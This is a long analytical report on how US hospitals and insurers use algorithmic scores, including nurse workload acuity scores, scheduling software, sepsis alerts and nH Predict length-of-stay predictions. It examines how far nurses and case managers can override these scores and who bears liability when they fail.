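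Nurses told Hwang about work that the software doesn't count. At Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, a nurse who teaches patients throughout their stay said she gets points for it only when they are about to be discharged. A children's cancer nurse described hours of preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before the child arrives, none of which counts towards staffing. He called the result "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the unit needs. This works particularly badly on units where patient numbers can rise quickly, such as the neurology intensive care unit at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, which can admit six to eight patients in a shift. When nurses there objected to losing spare staff, managers said they would staff only for the patients they had at the time.

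### A day shift for 24 patients

Suppose a hospital counts 10 points as one hour of nursing during a 12-hour shift. At 4 a.m., its software uses the charts to calculate how many nurses a ward will need from 7 a.m. Four of these hypothetical patients will share a nurse.

Mrs Diaz had bowel surgery two days ago. Her workload score is 33: 12 points for routine assessments, 9 for medicines, 6 for a drain and 6 for help with moving. She developed a fever at 1 a.m., and her nurse has checked her every hour since. Hourly checks are worth another 9 points, but the nurse is too busy to chart them until 5 a.m. The software reads the charts again at 8 a.m., an hour after the day shift begins.

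Ms Brown has just found out that she has diabetes. The day nurse will spend an hour teaching her and her husband to inject insulin. The lesson adds no points to her workload score because nobody has ordered her discharge yet.

| Patient | Main needs | Score at 4 a.m. | Score with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Adams | Help with walking after a hip operation, intravenous antibiotics | 26 | 26 |
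| Ms Brown | Blood sugar checks, insulin lesson | 18 | 28 |
| Mr Cole | Oxygen for pneumonia, frequent observations | 34 | 34 |
| Mrs Diaz | Drain, medicines, hourly checks for a fever | 33 | 42 |
| **Total** | | **111** | **130** |
| **Nurse hours** | | **11.1** | **13.0** |

On the 4 a.m. figures, one nurse can care for all four patients in a 12-hour shift with a lunch break. The patients actually need 13 hours of care, because those figures leave out an hour's lesson and a few late entries. If the ward has six groups like this one, the recorded scores add up to 66.6 hours, or 5.55 nurses, and the hospital sends six. The real need is 78 hours, or 6.5 nurses, so it should have sent seven.

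The late entries will at least reach the software at 8 a.m., whereas the lesson never will. But six nurses doing the work of seven will probably chart even later, which lowers the next prediction too. A vice president of National Nurses United who works at Kaiser calls this "a vicious cycle". Errors can also raise a score, for instance if the software still counts a transfusion that has finished or a patient who has gone home.

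### Changing the score, the assignment or the number of nurses

At 7 a.m. the charge nurse has six nurses and 78 hours of work. If she can change scores, she can raise Mrs Diaz to 42 and Ms Brown to 28. This corrects the record, but her nurses get no more time unless a manager acts on it. If she can change assignments, she can move Ms Brown to another nurse. That would help if the other nurse had less work, but here every nurse already has 13 hours of work to do in 12. Only a seventh nurse would provide enough hours, and a charge nurse with the authority to call one in could do so without changing any scores.

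Arguments about whether nurces can "override the algorithm" often treat these powers as one. Hospitals' documents are clearest about assignments, which they leave to the charge nurse. Houston Methodist's *Nurse Workload Acuity Score Column* told charge nurses that the new score would help them balance assignments, not replace their clinical discretion. In the infusion centres of UCSF Health in San Francisco, where outpatients receive drugs by drip, software from another company suggests which nurse should take a patient. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* reports that the charge nurse may accept or reject the suggestion. Charge nurses seem to use this power well, as UCLA Health found in its 2024 survey that they were doing a good job of evening out the work.

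Nurses have less power over the score itself. Asante, a hospital group in Oregon, decided that charge nurses should use only Epic to make assignments and look up patients' acuity and workload, instead of duplicating work in two programs. It said the biggest concern with this decision was the inability to override the scores. Nurses there can email a taskforce about the scoring, and Asante says that the taskforce reviews every message and makes changes quickly. This lets nurses help improve the rules for future patients, but it is unlikely to add a nurse to the current shift.

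Some older systems gave nurses more discretion. PatientCareLink's *Intensive Care Unit* (2016) describes one in which each type of patient corresponded to a range of nursing hours, and staff could separately enter unusual activities that took an hour or more. These entries did not change the patient's score. The ward could have used one to count Ms Brown's insulin lesson without overstating how sick she was.

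Deciding how many nurses to bring in usually falls to someone more senior. Children's Minnesota asks its charge nurses to make the assignments and its leadership to track staffing and anticipate busy periods. Keck is a partial exception. According to Hwang, its previous system let nurses add reasons why a patient deserved a higher acuity, and they feared losing this when the hospital announced a move to Clairvia. They were preparing to picket when managers conceded in a memo that a licensed registered nurse had the final say on how many hours of nursing were needed. The memo doesn't guarantee that anyone will be free to work those hours, and a nurse on the committee that dealt with the change said enforcing it was now up to nurses.

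The union wants control over staffing as well as scores. Its executive director told a Senate forum that clinicians need a legal right to override AI, which for nurses means "the right to determine nurse staffing and patient care" (Castillo 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). This would give nurses control of part of a hospital's budget. A right to correct scores would cost the hospital almost nothing, and the power charge nurses already have to assign patients to nurses costs it nothing.

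### What the union's surveys measured

National Nurses United has surveyed its members about AI at least twice. The earlier survey, published in June 2023, covered 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, 24% said that AI had steered them towards decisions on care or staffing that, in their own clinical view, were "not in the best interest of patients". The union asked only this group about overrides, or at least reported only their answers. The second survey ran from 18 January to 4 March 2024 and had more than 2,300 responses. Each of its percentages on scores and overrides is also based on a different group of respondents.

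| Survey | Nurses the percentage covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Those whom AI had prompted to act against their judgement (about 250) | 17% could override, 31% could not, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor |
| 2024 | Those whose employer uses an algorithm to determine acuity (about 1,150) | 69% said that its results did not match their own assessments |
| 2024 | Those in facilities with devices that record images and sound, for instance to score pain or assess wounds | 29% could not change the result |
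| 2024 | Those in facilities that use scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | 40% could not modify the score |

In the 2023 survey, about 43 nurses said they were allowed to override and about 78 said they were not. Those answers cover patient care as well as staffing, so some probably concern sepsis alerts and other prompts unrelated to workload.

The union's own press release ties the 29% to the devices for pain and wounds, and Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* also links it to wounds and pain. Hwang's article, however, gives the figure straight after those on acuity and describes it as the share of nurses who could not override the system when they disagreed with the AI's determinations. A reader could easily conclude that almost a third of nurses cannot change an acuity score. The 40%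 is more relevant, but it concerns predictions of complications, not workload scores. Neither survey therefore shows how many nurses cannot change the score that helps determine their staffing.

Sixty percent of respondents rejected a statement that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. That statement is the only one that the union's press release quotes in full. The release summarises the question behind the 69% without giving its exact wording. Nurses who said that their assessments don't match the computer's could disagree with one score a month or with every score. The percentage also doesn't distinguish scores that were too low from ones that were too high, although the nurses the union quotes all complain of low ones.

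All the respondents in 2024 belonged to a union that was campaigning for an immediate pause on AI in health care. Members who were angry about the software had more reason to answer than members who had barely noticed it. The surveys are good evidence that hundreds of nurses distrust these scores, but not of how common the problem is among American nurses or hospitals.

### What hospitals asked their nurses

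California requires hospitals to check their scoring. Title 22 of the state's Code of Regulations sets minimum numbers of nurses, including one for every two patients in intensive care and one for every five on a general medical or surgical ward. Section 70217 also requires hospitals to add staff according to a patient classification system, a documented method of working out how much nursing each patient needs on each shift. On the invented ward of 24 patients, the ratio would guarantee five nurses, and the sixth and seventh would depend on the score.

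The regulation requires the classification system to reflect a registered nurse's assessment of the patient. A committee must also review, at least once a year, whether the system measures patients' needs accurately. At least half of the committee's members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the committee finds that the system needs adjusting, the hospital has 30 days to adjust it.

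This gives the committee a power over the scoring rules that Australia's home-care assessors do not have. The regulation is less clear about what a single nurse can do during a shift. A system might "reflect" her assessment because she can correct the score, or merely because the software reads what she has charted. The union would prefer the first reading, but the second is much easier for a hospital with an automatic score to satisfy.

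Kaiser Permanente's *Enhancing care precision with EPIC Validation leadership* describes an annual check that Kaiser says supports the Title 22 requirements. In 2024, nurses on four units each validated three of their patients per shift, and those in intensive care validated two. They used their own judgement and chose a mix of patients with low, medium and high scores. The mix covers the whole range of scores, but because the nurses picked the patients, their answers would not show how often the score is wrong for patients in general. The account gives no results and mentions no changes to the scoring.

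UCLA Health has been more open. It introduced its tool in 2021 and has since collected 15,000 surveys from nurses. It gives detailed results for 1,467 of them, from a round in early 2024. Nurses completed a survey for each of their patients, ranked the patients from most to least difficult that day, and supplied the scores so that the organisers could check whether they put the patients in the same order. UCLA counted 174 mismatches, or 12% of the surveys. The proportion was similar in intensive care, on general wards and in maternity units, and every group exceeded the hospital's target of 80% agreement.

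Ranking is a sensible test of whether a score can help a charge nurse share out patients fairly, but a poor test of whether the ward has enough nurses. If the software cut every score on the invented ward by a quarter, the patients would stay in the same order and agreement would be perfect. But the 78 hours of work would be recorded as 58.5, and the hospital would send five nurses instead of seven. Finding such an error requires comparing the scores with the time care actually takes.

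UCLA's figures and the union's may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a nurse disagrees with 12% of scores and has four patients each shift. If the disagreements are independent, she will disagree with at least one score on about 40% of her shifts (1 − 0.88⁴). After a few weeks, she could truthfully tell her union that the computer's assessments don't match hers, even if she also told UCLA that she agrees with most of them.

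The reasons for the mismatches also support some of what the union's members say. UCLA recruited 26 nurses to investigate, and the causes they found included late or missing charting and missing records of psychosocial care and care management. Nurses described similar gaps to Hwang. The reviewers also found medicines and transfusions that had finished, and patients who had recently arrived, moved or left, which could make a score too high or too low.

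It is harder to tell whether the nurses' answers changed the scoring, because UCLA names no rule or weight that it changed as a result. Ida Anderson, a director of nursing there, did say that the purpose was to find gaps and fix them, and a charge nurse said she valued the chance to make periodic adjustments. Agreement fell from 98% after the first year to just under 90%, which Anderson took as a sign that nurses had "thought about other things they need to document". If the remedy is more documentation, nurses will have to spend more time charting to get credit for their work. Giving points for teaching whenever a doctor or nurse has planned it would put less of that burden on them.

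### HCA's scheduling software

Timpani, which the hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed with the data company Palantir, schedules nurses and does not score patients. It generates a schedule from nurses' skills and preferences and predicted patient numbers, and a manager then reviews it. HCA staff said in 2023 that this had cut scheduling time from 10–20 hours a month to one hour, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. More than 130 HCA hospitals now use the software.

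Nurses and HCA disagree about who has the final say. HCA says nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarises an article in *Wired*. A critical care nurse and union leader in Florida said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and the software had assigned her to different ones more than half the time. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the schedule and finds nobody. Her story is a composite of what real nurses told Wells and Park.

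The report draws on eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 participants, all members of National Nurses United. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the tool's effects, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). The report acknowledges that it can't establish how common these experiences are. The union has since surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and says the results show that the tool makes understaffed shifts more likely. Nurses protested in Tampa on 2 December 2026 to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir, which has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software helps hospitals and prevents deaths (WUSF, *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm*, 2026). The union was also starting contract talks at 18 HCA facilities,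 according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), which gave it another reason to press the issue.

HCA's description and the nurses' experience can both be true. A unit with 40 nurses who each work 12 shifts a month has 480 shifts to fill. A manager who has an hour for the whole schedule can spend 7.5 seconds on each shift. She can fix obvious gaps but can't weigh every request, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms she has formal authority over the schedule, while the software determines most of it. HCA could test this by publishing how often its managers change Timpani's schedules.

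## Telephone triage and sepsis alerts that nurses are expected to follow

Telephone triage and sepsis alerts concern one patient at a time, so a death is easier to trace to them than to a workload score, which covers a whole ward. The nurse may have only minutes to respond. She can usually dispute the result, but her employer expects her to act on it. She may have to explain why she didn't refuse if the patient is harmed after she follows it, but she has even more to explain if the patient is harmed after she refuses.

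### A call to Kaiser's advice line

Around noon on 7 March 2018, Christina Flach called Kaiser Permanente's helpline about her husband Ken, a former Wimbledon doubles champion aged 54. According to Professional Negligence Law Reporter's *Failure to refer patient to emergency room* (2022), she told an advice nurse that over six days he had been weak and wheezing, coughed up orange mucus and felt burning in his chest. The nurse booked him a telephone appointment with a doctor for four hours later. In a call of about three minutes, the doctor concluded that Ken had an infection of the upper airways, told him to rest and rinse his nose, and prescribed something for the cough. By the next morning Ken was much worse, and his wife drove him to an emergency room, where doctors found pneumonia, septic shock and failing lungs and kidneys. He died on 12 March.

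His family brought a claim against three Kaiser organisations. They argued that the orange mucus should have led the nurse to contact the on-call advice doctor or send him to an emergency room, and that the doctor should have referred him for an X-ray that day. In February 2022 an arbitrator, ruling privately in place of a court, awarded them almost $3 million. According to the family's account in 24-7PressRelease's *Kaiser Permanente Found Responsible for Death of Two-Time Wimbledon Champion Ken Flach* (2022), the arbitrator found that the nurse and the doctor both handled the calls below an acceptable standard of care.

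Neither account mentions a script or software, so we can't tell from the award whether the nurse was following a protocol or had a duty to depart from one. The family's case rested on how she responded to what the caller said. *Call Center Liability*, a guide to lawsuits over telephone triage, describes the legal standard as what a reasonable nurse or doctor with similar training and experience would have done. The standard allows a range of responses, and care is negligent only if it falls below that range.

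Following a script gives a nurse limited protection from a finding of negligence. Suppose a man calls, the nurse picks "cough" from a menu, and none of the follow-up questions is about the colour of his mucus. The software recommends a telephone appointment and she books it. If every reasonable nurse would have sent a man with those symptoms to hospital, she has been negligent even though she did what her employer asked. It may not help her that the other nurses on the line use the same menu. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello notes that under an influential 2024 restatement of American malpractice law, clinicians are judged by what their profession regards as competent, and that common practice may fall short of it.

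*Call Center Liability* attributes more than 95% of the direct causes of telephone triage failures to omissions or under-referral (sending callers to less urgent care than they need). Another Kaiser arbitration fits that pattern. Jury Verdict Alert's *Doe v. Kaiser* records a $2.74 million award in 2015 over a mother of two who repeatedly called the advice line with pneumonia-like symptoms, but whom doctors did not see until it was too late. A nurse who departs from a script to send someone to hospital therefore seems to run little legal risk. Unnecessary referrals may crowd emergency rooms, but the patients are unlikely to sue her over them.

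### What it costs to leave the script

Seven current and former Kaiser advice nurses told The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) that managers routinely criticised them or summoned them to a performance meeting if they spent more than 15 minutes on a call. Nurses also said they were told to keep to a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. Pa Vue, who has attended such meetings as a union representative, has seen nurses receive lower performance scores for going against the software's recommendation on professional grounds. Others lost marks for making an appointment without consulting a doctor. Vue says her own score once fell because she repeated advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem.

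These penalties are small. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, another nurse and union steward, said she had not seen anyone lose their job over long calls. But a small monthly penalty can influence a nurse more than a disaster she may never hear about. A nurse's contact with the patient ends when she hangs up, so if she departs from the script and saves someone's life, she may see only the lower mark.

Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance, and that people review and oversee the tools in its call centres. The nurses' union had a reason to publicise complaints, because it was about to negotiate a new contract in which AI was a likely issue. A 2024 public records request found no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times, but this is only mildly reassuring because patients cannot know what a hurried nurse left out.

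### England's call handlers

People who ring NHS 111, England's health line for urgent but not life-threatening problems, usually speak first to a call handler without clinical training. The handler must ask the questions in software called NHS Pathways and enter the answers. The software then determines what kind of care the caller needs and how soon, which makes its result a triage score. The handler cannot override this result but can pass a disputed case to a clinician.

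It makes sense to bind an untrained call handler this closely to the script because, unlike a nurse, she has no training to draw on and would be guessing if she departed from it. Scripts also help trained staff. In Harvard RMF's *Pedi Phone Case*, an interview about American children's clinics, the speaker says that standard protocols lead to more focused questioning because nobody can easily remember everything they should ask. Having untrained handlers follow scripts also saves clinicians' time for the calls that need them.

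Its weakness is that it relies on an untrained person to notice when something is wrong. If none of the questions cover orange mucus, a handler who hears about it may not realise that it matters. A nurse should realise this, which is the main reason to employ one. And escalation helps only if a clinician is free to take the call.

The two designs also divide responsibility differently. A handler who asks every question properly and passes on her doubts has done her job, and it is reasonable to hold the people who wrote the questions responsible for a bad result. An American advice nurse under pressure to keep to a script may have little more freedom than the handler, but the law still expects her to exercise a nurse's judgement.

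### From a risk score to a drip

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and a major cause of death in American hospitals. Because early treatment matters, many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for warning signs. Mello describes a hypothetical system called VitalSign, which scans 60 factors every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if it estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 25% or more.

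The alert then sets off a protocol with a deadline. A common American version allows three hours to take blood for tests, start antibiotics and, if the patient's blood pressure is very low, give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight through a drip (1.8 litres for someone who weighs 60 kg). A nurse may disagree with the alert because she doubts that the patient has sepsis, or accept it but think that one of the treatments would do harm. A dispute of each kind has been widely reported.

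Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm hadn't taken the patient's leukaemia into account. According to a Becker's Hospital Review summary of her 2023 account to *The Wall Street Journal*, hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could have faced discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. The blood draw exposed him to a risk of infection and could increase his costs.

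UC Davis told the newspaper that the protocol was a recommendation. If an alert made no sense for a patient, it said, a nurse should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and she would not be disciplined for overriding it unless she did something "blatantly against standards of care". In Beebe's account the call to the doctor is a request for permission, whereas in the hospital's it is closer to a consultation. Either way, the nurse has to interrupt a doctor to avoid a blood test she could finish in a few minutes. The hospital's assurance about discipline also may not protect her when she most needs it, because if she overrides an alert and the patient does have sepsis, her decision may well look blatantly wrong afterwards.

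The second dispute, reported in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, happened in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the department, to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start a drip. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were already struggling, and he warned that the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

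Hart could refuse to start the drip, but a doctor had to change the treatment. His refusal left a woman's dangerously low blood pressure untreated. If the doctor had been out of earshot, Hart would have had to find one quickly, and the charge nurse might have asked someone else to start the drip. The article does not mention any punishment or what he risked by refusing. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

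The patient may have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, and still been in danger from the fluid, so the authority to change the score would not have solved Hart's problem. He needed the authority to accept the warning but reject one of the treatments. Beebe, who thought the warning itself was wrong, needed the authority to cancel the whole protocol.

### How good the alerts are

Beebe's alerts came from Epic, the company whose workload scores many American hospitals use for staffing. In 2021, researchers outside the company tested Epic's first sepsis model and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic replied in 2024 that the finding did not reflect its updated model, released the previous autumn, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*. The company said that hospitals using the new version had seen "more timely alerts and fewer false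 positives". By February 2026, Epic was also citing studies in clinical settings that it said showed its sepsis model improved outcomes.

The second version is a different model, so the 2021 result should not count against it. But Epic's 2024 description of the improvements omits the figure that made the first model notorious. To show why this matters, the invented example below assumes 1,000 patients, of whom 60 develop sepsis, and starts with a model that misses two-thirds of those 60.

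| | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 40 | 130 | 13% |
| Revision that halves false alerts | 20 | 40 | 65 | 24% |
| Revision that catches twice as many cases | 40 | 20 | 130 | 24% |

Under either revision, about one alert in four would be right, instead of one in eight. But the first revision would still miss 40 patients, and the second would miss 20. A hospital that knows only that it has fewer false alerts can't tell whether its nurses can safely relax when there is no alert. Beebe, who has also complained about false alarms, says she has sent patients to intensive care without the system ever raising an alert.

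An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth following, depending on what the nurse has to do next. Suppose a blood test does 1 unit of harm to the patient, through pain, cost and a small risk of infection, and failing to test someone with sepsis does 50. If p is the probability of sepsis, testing does less harm on average whenever

50p > 1

that is, whenever p is above 2%. The original model's alerts are right 13% of the time, so the nurse should draw the blood unless she knows enough about the patient to bring the probability below 2%. Beebe may have known enough, but one negative test doesn't settle that, because most patients tested at a 13% risk will turn out not to have sepsis.

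Giving fluid to a patient on dialysis requires a higher probability of sepsis than a blood test does. If the fluid does 20 units of harm and withholding it from someone with sepsis does 50, the probability must exceed 40% to justify starting the drip. The same alert that justifies Beebe's blood test falls far short of justifying Hart's drip. The real harms are hard to measure, and a doctor may have a better option than either giving the fluid or doing nothing, as Hart's did. But a rule that treated both orders alike would be hard to defend. A hospital could reasonably expect nurses to carry out the blood test by default and require a fresh decision about the fluid.

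UC Davis makes a similar case. It calls the alert a probability and a starting point for people's own assessment, and says an early alert is in patients' interests because sepsis can develop quickly and is often fatal. That case is persuasive for one patient, but across a hospital, false alerts take up time that other patients need. If each of the 130 false alerts in the table took a nurse 15 minutes, together they would take more than 32 hours. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team were false. He said bedside staff still have to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care team.

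Nurses can sometimes influence whether a hospital keeps an alert system. In 2023 UC Davis tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe found its alerts too vague to act on. She also questioned the claim that it would help detect bleeding in the brain, because it did not measure earlier signs such as slurred speech and drowsiness. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device detected it.

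A team at Columbia University built a warning score, Concern, from signs that nurses are worried about a patient. It tracks how often and in what ways nurses check on the patient, because the researchers found that extra checks and notes such as "seems off" often preceded a decline. Becker's Hospital Review reported that, in the first results, the model gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a Concern alert prompts the nurse to work out what is wrong with the patient. The score might help a nurse whose worry has not yet persuaded a doctor, but it would miss patients whom a busy nurse had no time to check.

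### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the position these nurses fear the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, even after having little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

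The Flach case supports her argument only in part. The nurse and the doctor took the blame, by the family's account, but their employer paid the award. It is also unclear whether the nurse had little control. The family argued that she could have called a doctor or sent the patient to hospital, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that software stopped her. The Markup's interviews describe pressures that might discourage nurses from doing either, but the nurses interviewed were speaking eight years after the call.

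Beebe's case shows that fear of blame can influence a nurse's decision even when no accident has happened. No one blamed her for anything, but she carried out a test she believed was wrong, partly because she expected trouble if she refused and turned out to be mistaken. Hart accepted that risk. The doctor, who had the authority to decide, then intervened and took over the decision and most of the responsibility for it.

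Mello's invented case fits Elish's argument better than any of the real ones. Before the hospital bought VitalSign, nurses checked every patient for sepsis at the start of each shift, using their own observation and a simpler calculator. The new tool is more accurate on average, but it raises no alert for Mr Park, whose vital signs were already unusual because of other illnesses and recent surgery. By the time his nurse, Ms Dee, notices he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies. People may ask why she didn't watch him more closely, but it would be at least as fair to ask whether the hospital told her that the tool might fail patients like him, and whether it should have kept the old checks.

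Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary people would judge a clinician harshly for departing from a recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) asked members of the public to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Participants considered whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI. They judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care most favorably. When the advice was non-standard, rejecting it did not necessarily lead to a more favorable judgment. If people judge nurses in the same way, Beebe was wise to draw the blood, whatever she thought of the alert. However, the participants were judging doctors in imagined cases, and a real court would also hear from expert witnesses.

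In *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 157 of 202 nurses (78%) were concerned about their responsibility if an AI system gave a wrong recommendation, and 149 (74%) were concerned about dismissing a correct one. Both concerns are reasonable, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, because while medical AI is still spreading, a clinician may be liable for following bad advice and also for disregarding good advice.

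Few such cases have reached the courts. Mello finds little evidence of legal claims over software and lists several obstacles to bringing them. Patients have to prove that someone owed them a duty, breached it and thereby injured them. If nobody can see how a model reached its result, patients will find it hard to show that a clinician was unreasonable to accept or reject it, or that a defect caused the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* relays a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

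Mello and the 2026 review both advise clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. This would protect a nurse like Hart, who could write "dialysis catheter, risk of fluid in lungs" in a few seconds. It would help less if a nurse followed an alert because she had no time to question it. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* reports that Romanian law gives each nurse a personal duty of care, which she cannot delegate and which an algorithm's recommendation does not displace. Her reasons for following an alert may therefore matter a good deal there.

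California came close to limiting how far companies could shift the blame to nurses. Liz Ortega, the state assembly member behind AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in a "double bind" because they were blamed if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. One part of the bill would have protected them from their employers, and another dealt with lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes the bill's April text, under which a company that developed or used a clinical AI system could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the harm.

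Suppose a jury would hold a developer 40% responsible for a death, the hospital 40% and the nurse who followed the software 20%. If her failure to override the software is a superseding cause, the developer is no longer liable. The hospital benefits less, because an employer usually has to pay for its own nurse's negligence, as Kaiser did. Under the April text, the developer could still have argued that the nurse deserved more than 20% of the blame, but not that her mistake removed its own liability.

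A coalition that included the state's medical and hospital associations opposed the bill as too broad and called some of its provisions, including those on liability, overly restrictive. The governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Under existing California law, a developer cannot argue in its defense that its software caused the harm autonomously, but it can still try to argue that the nurse should have overridden the software.

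## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay prediction and the targets set for staff

In 2020, UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for people in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare (public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over) that private insurers run. The naviHealth software nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers could approve a longer stay, but naviHealth reportedly judged them by how closely their patients' stays matched the estimate. Staff could reportedly lose their jobs for straying from it.

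### How the software arrives at a number of days

UnitedHealth's nH Predict scores acuity in days, as a predicted length of stay. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company says that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. The result includes the expected length of stay, a discharge date and an assessment of the patient's mobility and cognition, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

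The simplest tool of this kind would average the stays of similar patients. If the five closest matches stayed 12, 15, 16, 18 and 22 days, it would predict 16.6 days, although one of them stayed more than five days longer than that. nH Predict is presumably more elaborate, but any such prediction describes a group, and an individual patient may need to stay longer than predicted.

Past stays are also a doubtful guide to how much care people need. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the health news site STAT, as Futurism reports. Some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If the patient who stayed 12 days went home because her insurer stopped paying, the software still treats 12 days as the length of stay someone like her needs. And if naviHealth adds new stays to the database, staff who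 keep stays close to the predictions will make those predictions look accurate.

### From the prediction to a refusal

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how it decides whether to keep paying for a nursing home stay. A case manager, whom the company calls a care coordinator, is a nurse, physical therapist or other licensed professional. She uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge, such as by arranging help at home, and to help choose a date for reviewing the stay. On that date she collects records from the nursing home. She can authorise more days herself or refer the case to a medical director, a physician who decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. Only a medical director can refuse to authorise more days. About 1,500 case managers work on continuing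 stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

On paper, the case manager can override the prediction on their own, but only in the patient's favour. Australian senators wanted to give home-care assessors this kind of power.

UnitedHealth has said since the lawsuit began that nH Predict does not decide coverage. Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage* reproduces a 2023 statement in which a UnitedHealth subsidiary called the tool "a guide" for telling families and caregivers what help a patient may need. The 2026 memorandum goes further, stating that medical directors refuse coverage "without relying on nH Predict".

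At least one patient's records are hard to reconcile with that. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated naviHealth, obtained the file of a woman named Walter, for whom the algorithm had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before payment was refused, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified. The file shows a naviHealth physician using the prediction as a reason, but it isn't direct evidence about UnitedHealth's own members, because Walter was insured by a different company, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care.

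The prediction could also influence refusals even if no medical director ever saw it, because it helps determine when the case manager reviews whether the patient still needs to stay. On day 16, a patient may qualify for another week, or their progress may be just ambiguous enough for the case manager to refer the case. According to the memorandum, case managers set the dates using their own clinical judgement, so it matters what the company rewarded them for.

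### The 3% and 1% targets

The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to less than 1%. Futurism dates the first target to 2022 and the second to 2023. *Denied by AI*, an Online Journalism Awards entry describing STAT's series, calls the 1% figure an "overall" target and says that employees who did not keep to the predictions faced termination.

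These accounts all rest on STAT's reporting, as does the 1% figure in the complaint, so they are less independent than they look. STAT did have good evidence. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says the 2023 target appears in naviHealth's internal documents.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph that contains the target, which also alleges that the company meant to limit its employees' discretion and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated. The denial isn't itemized, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the number, the motive or the punishments.

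### A patient who needs six more days

Mr Reed, a hypothetical 78-year-old patient, is recovering from a broken hip. The software predicts he will need 20 days in a nursing home. On day 18 he still can't climb the stairs to his flat, and his case manager thinks he needs 26 days. She has 40 patients this quarter, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, for a total of 800 days.

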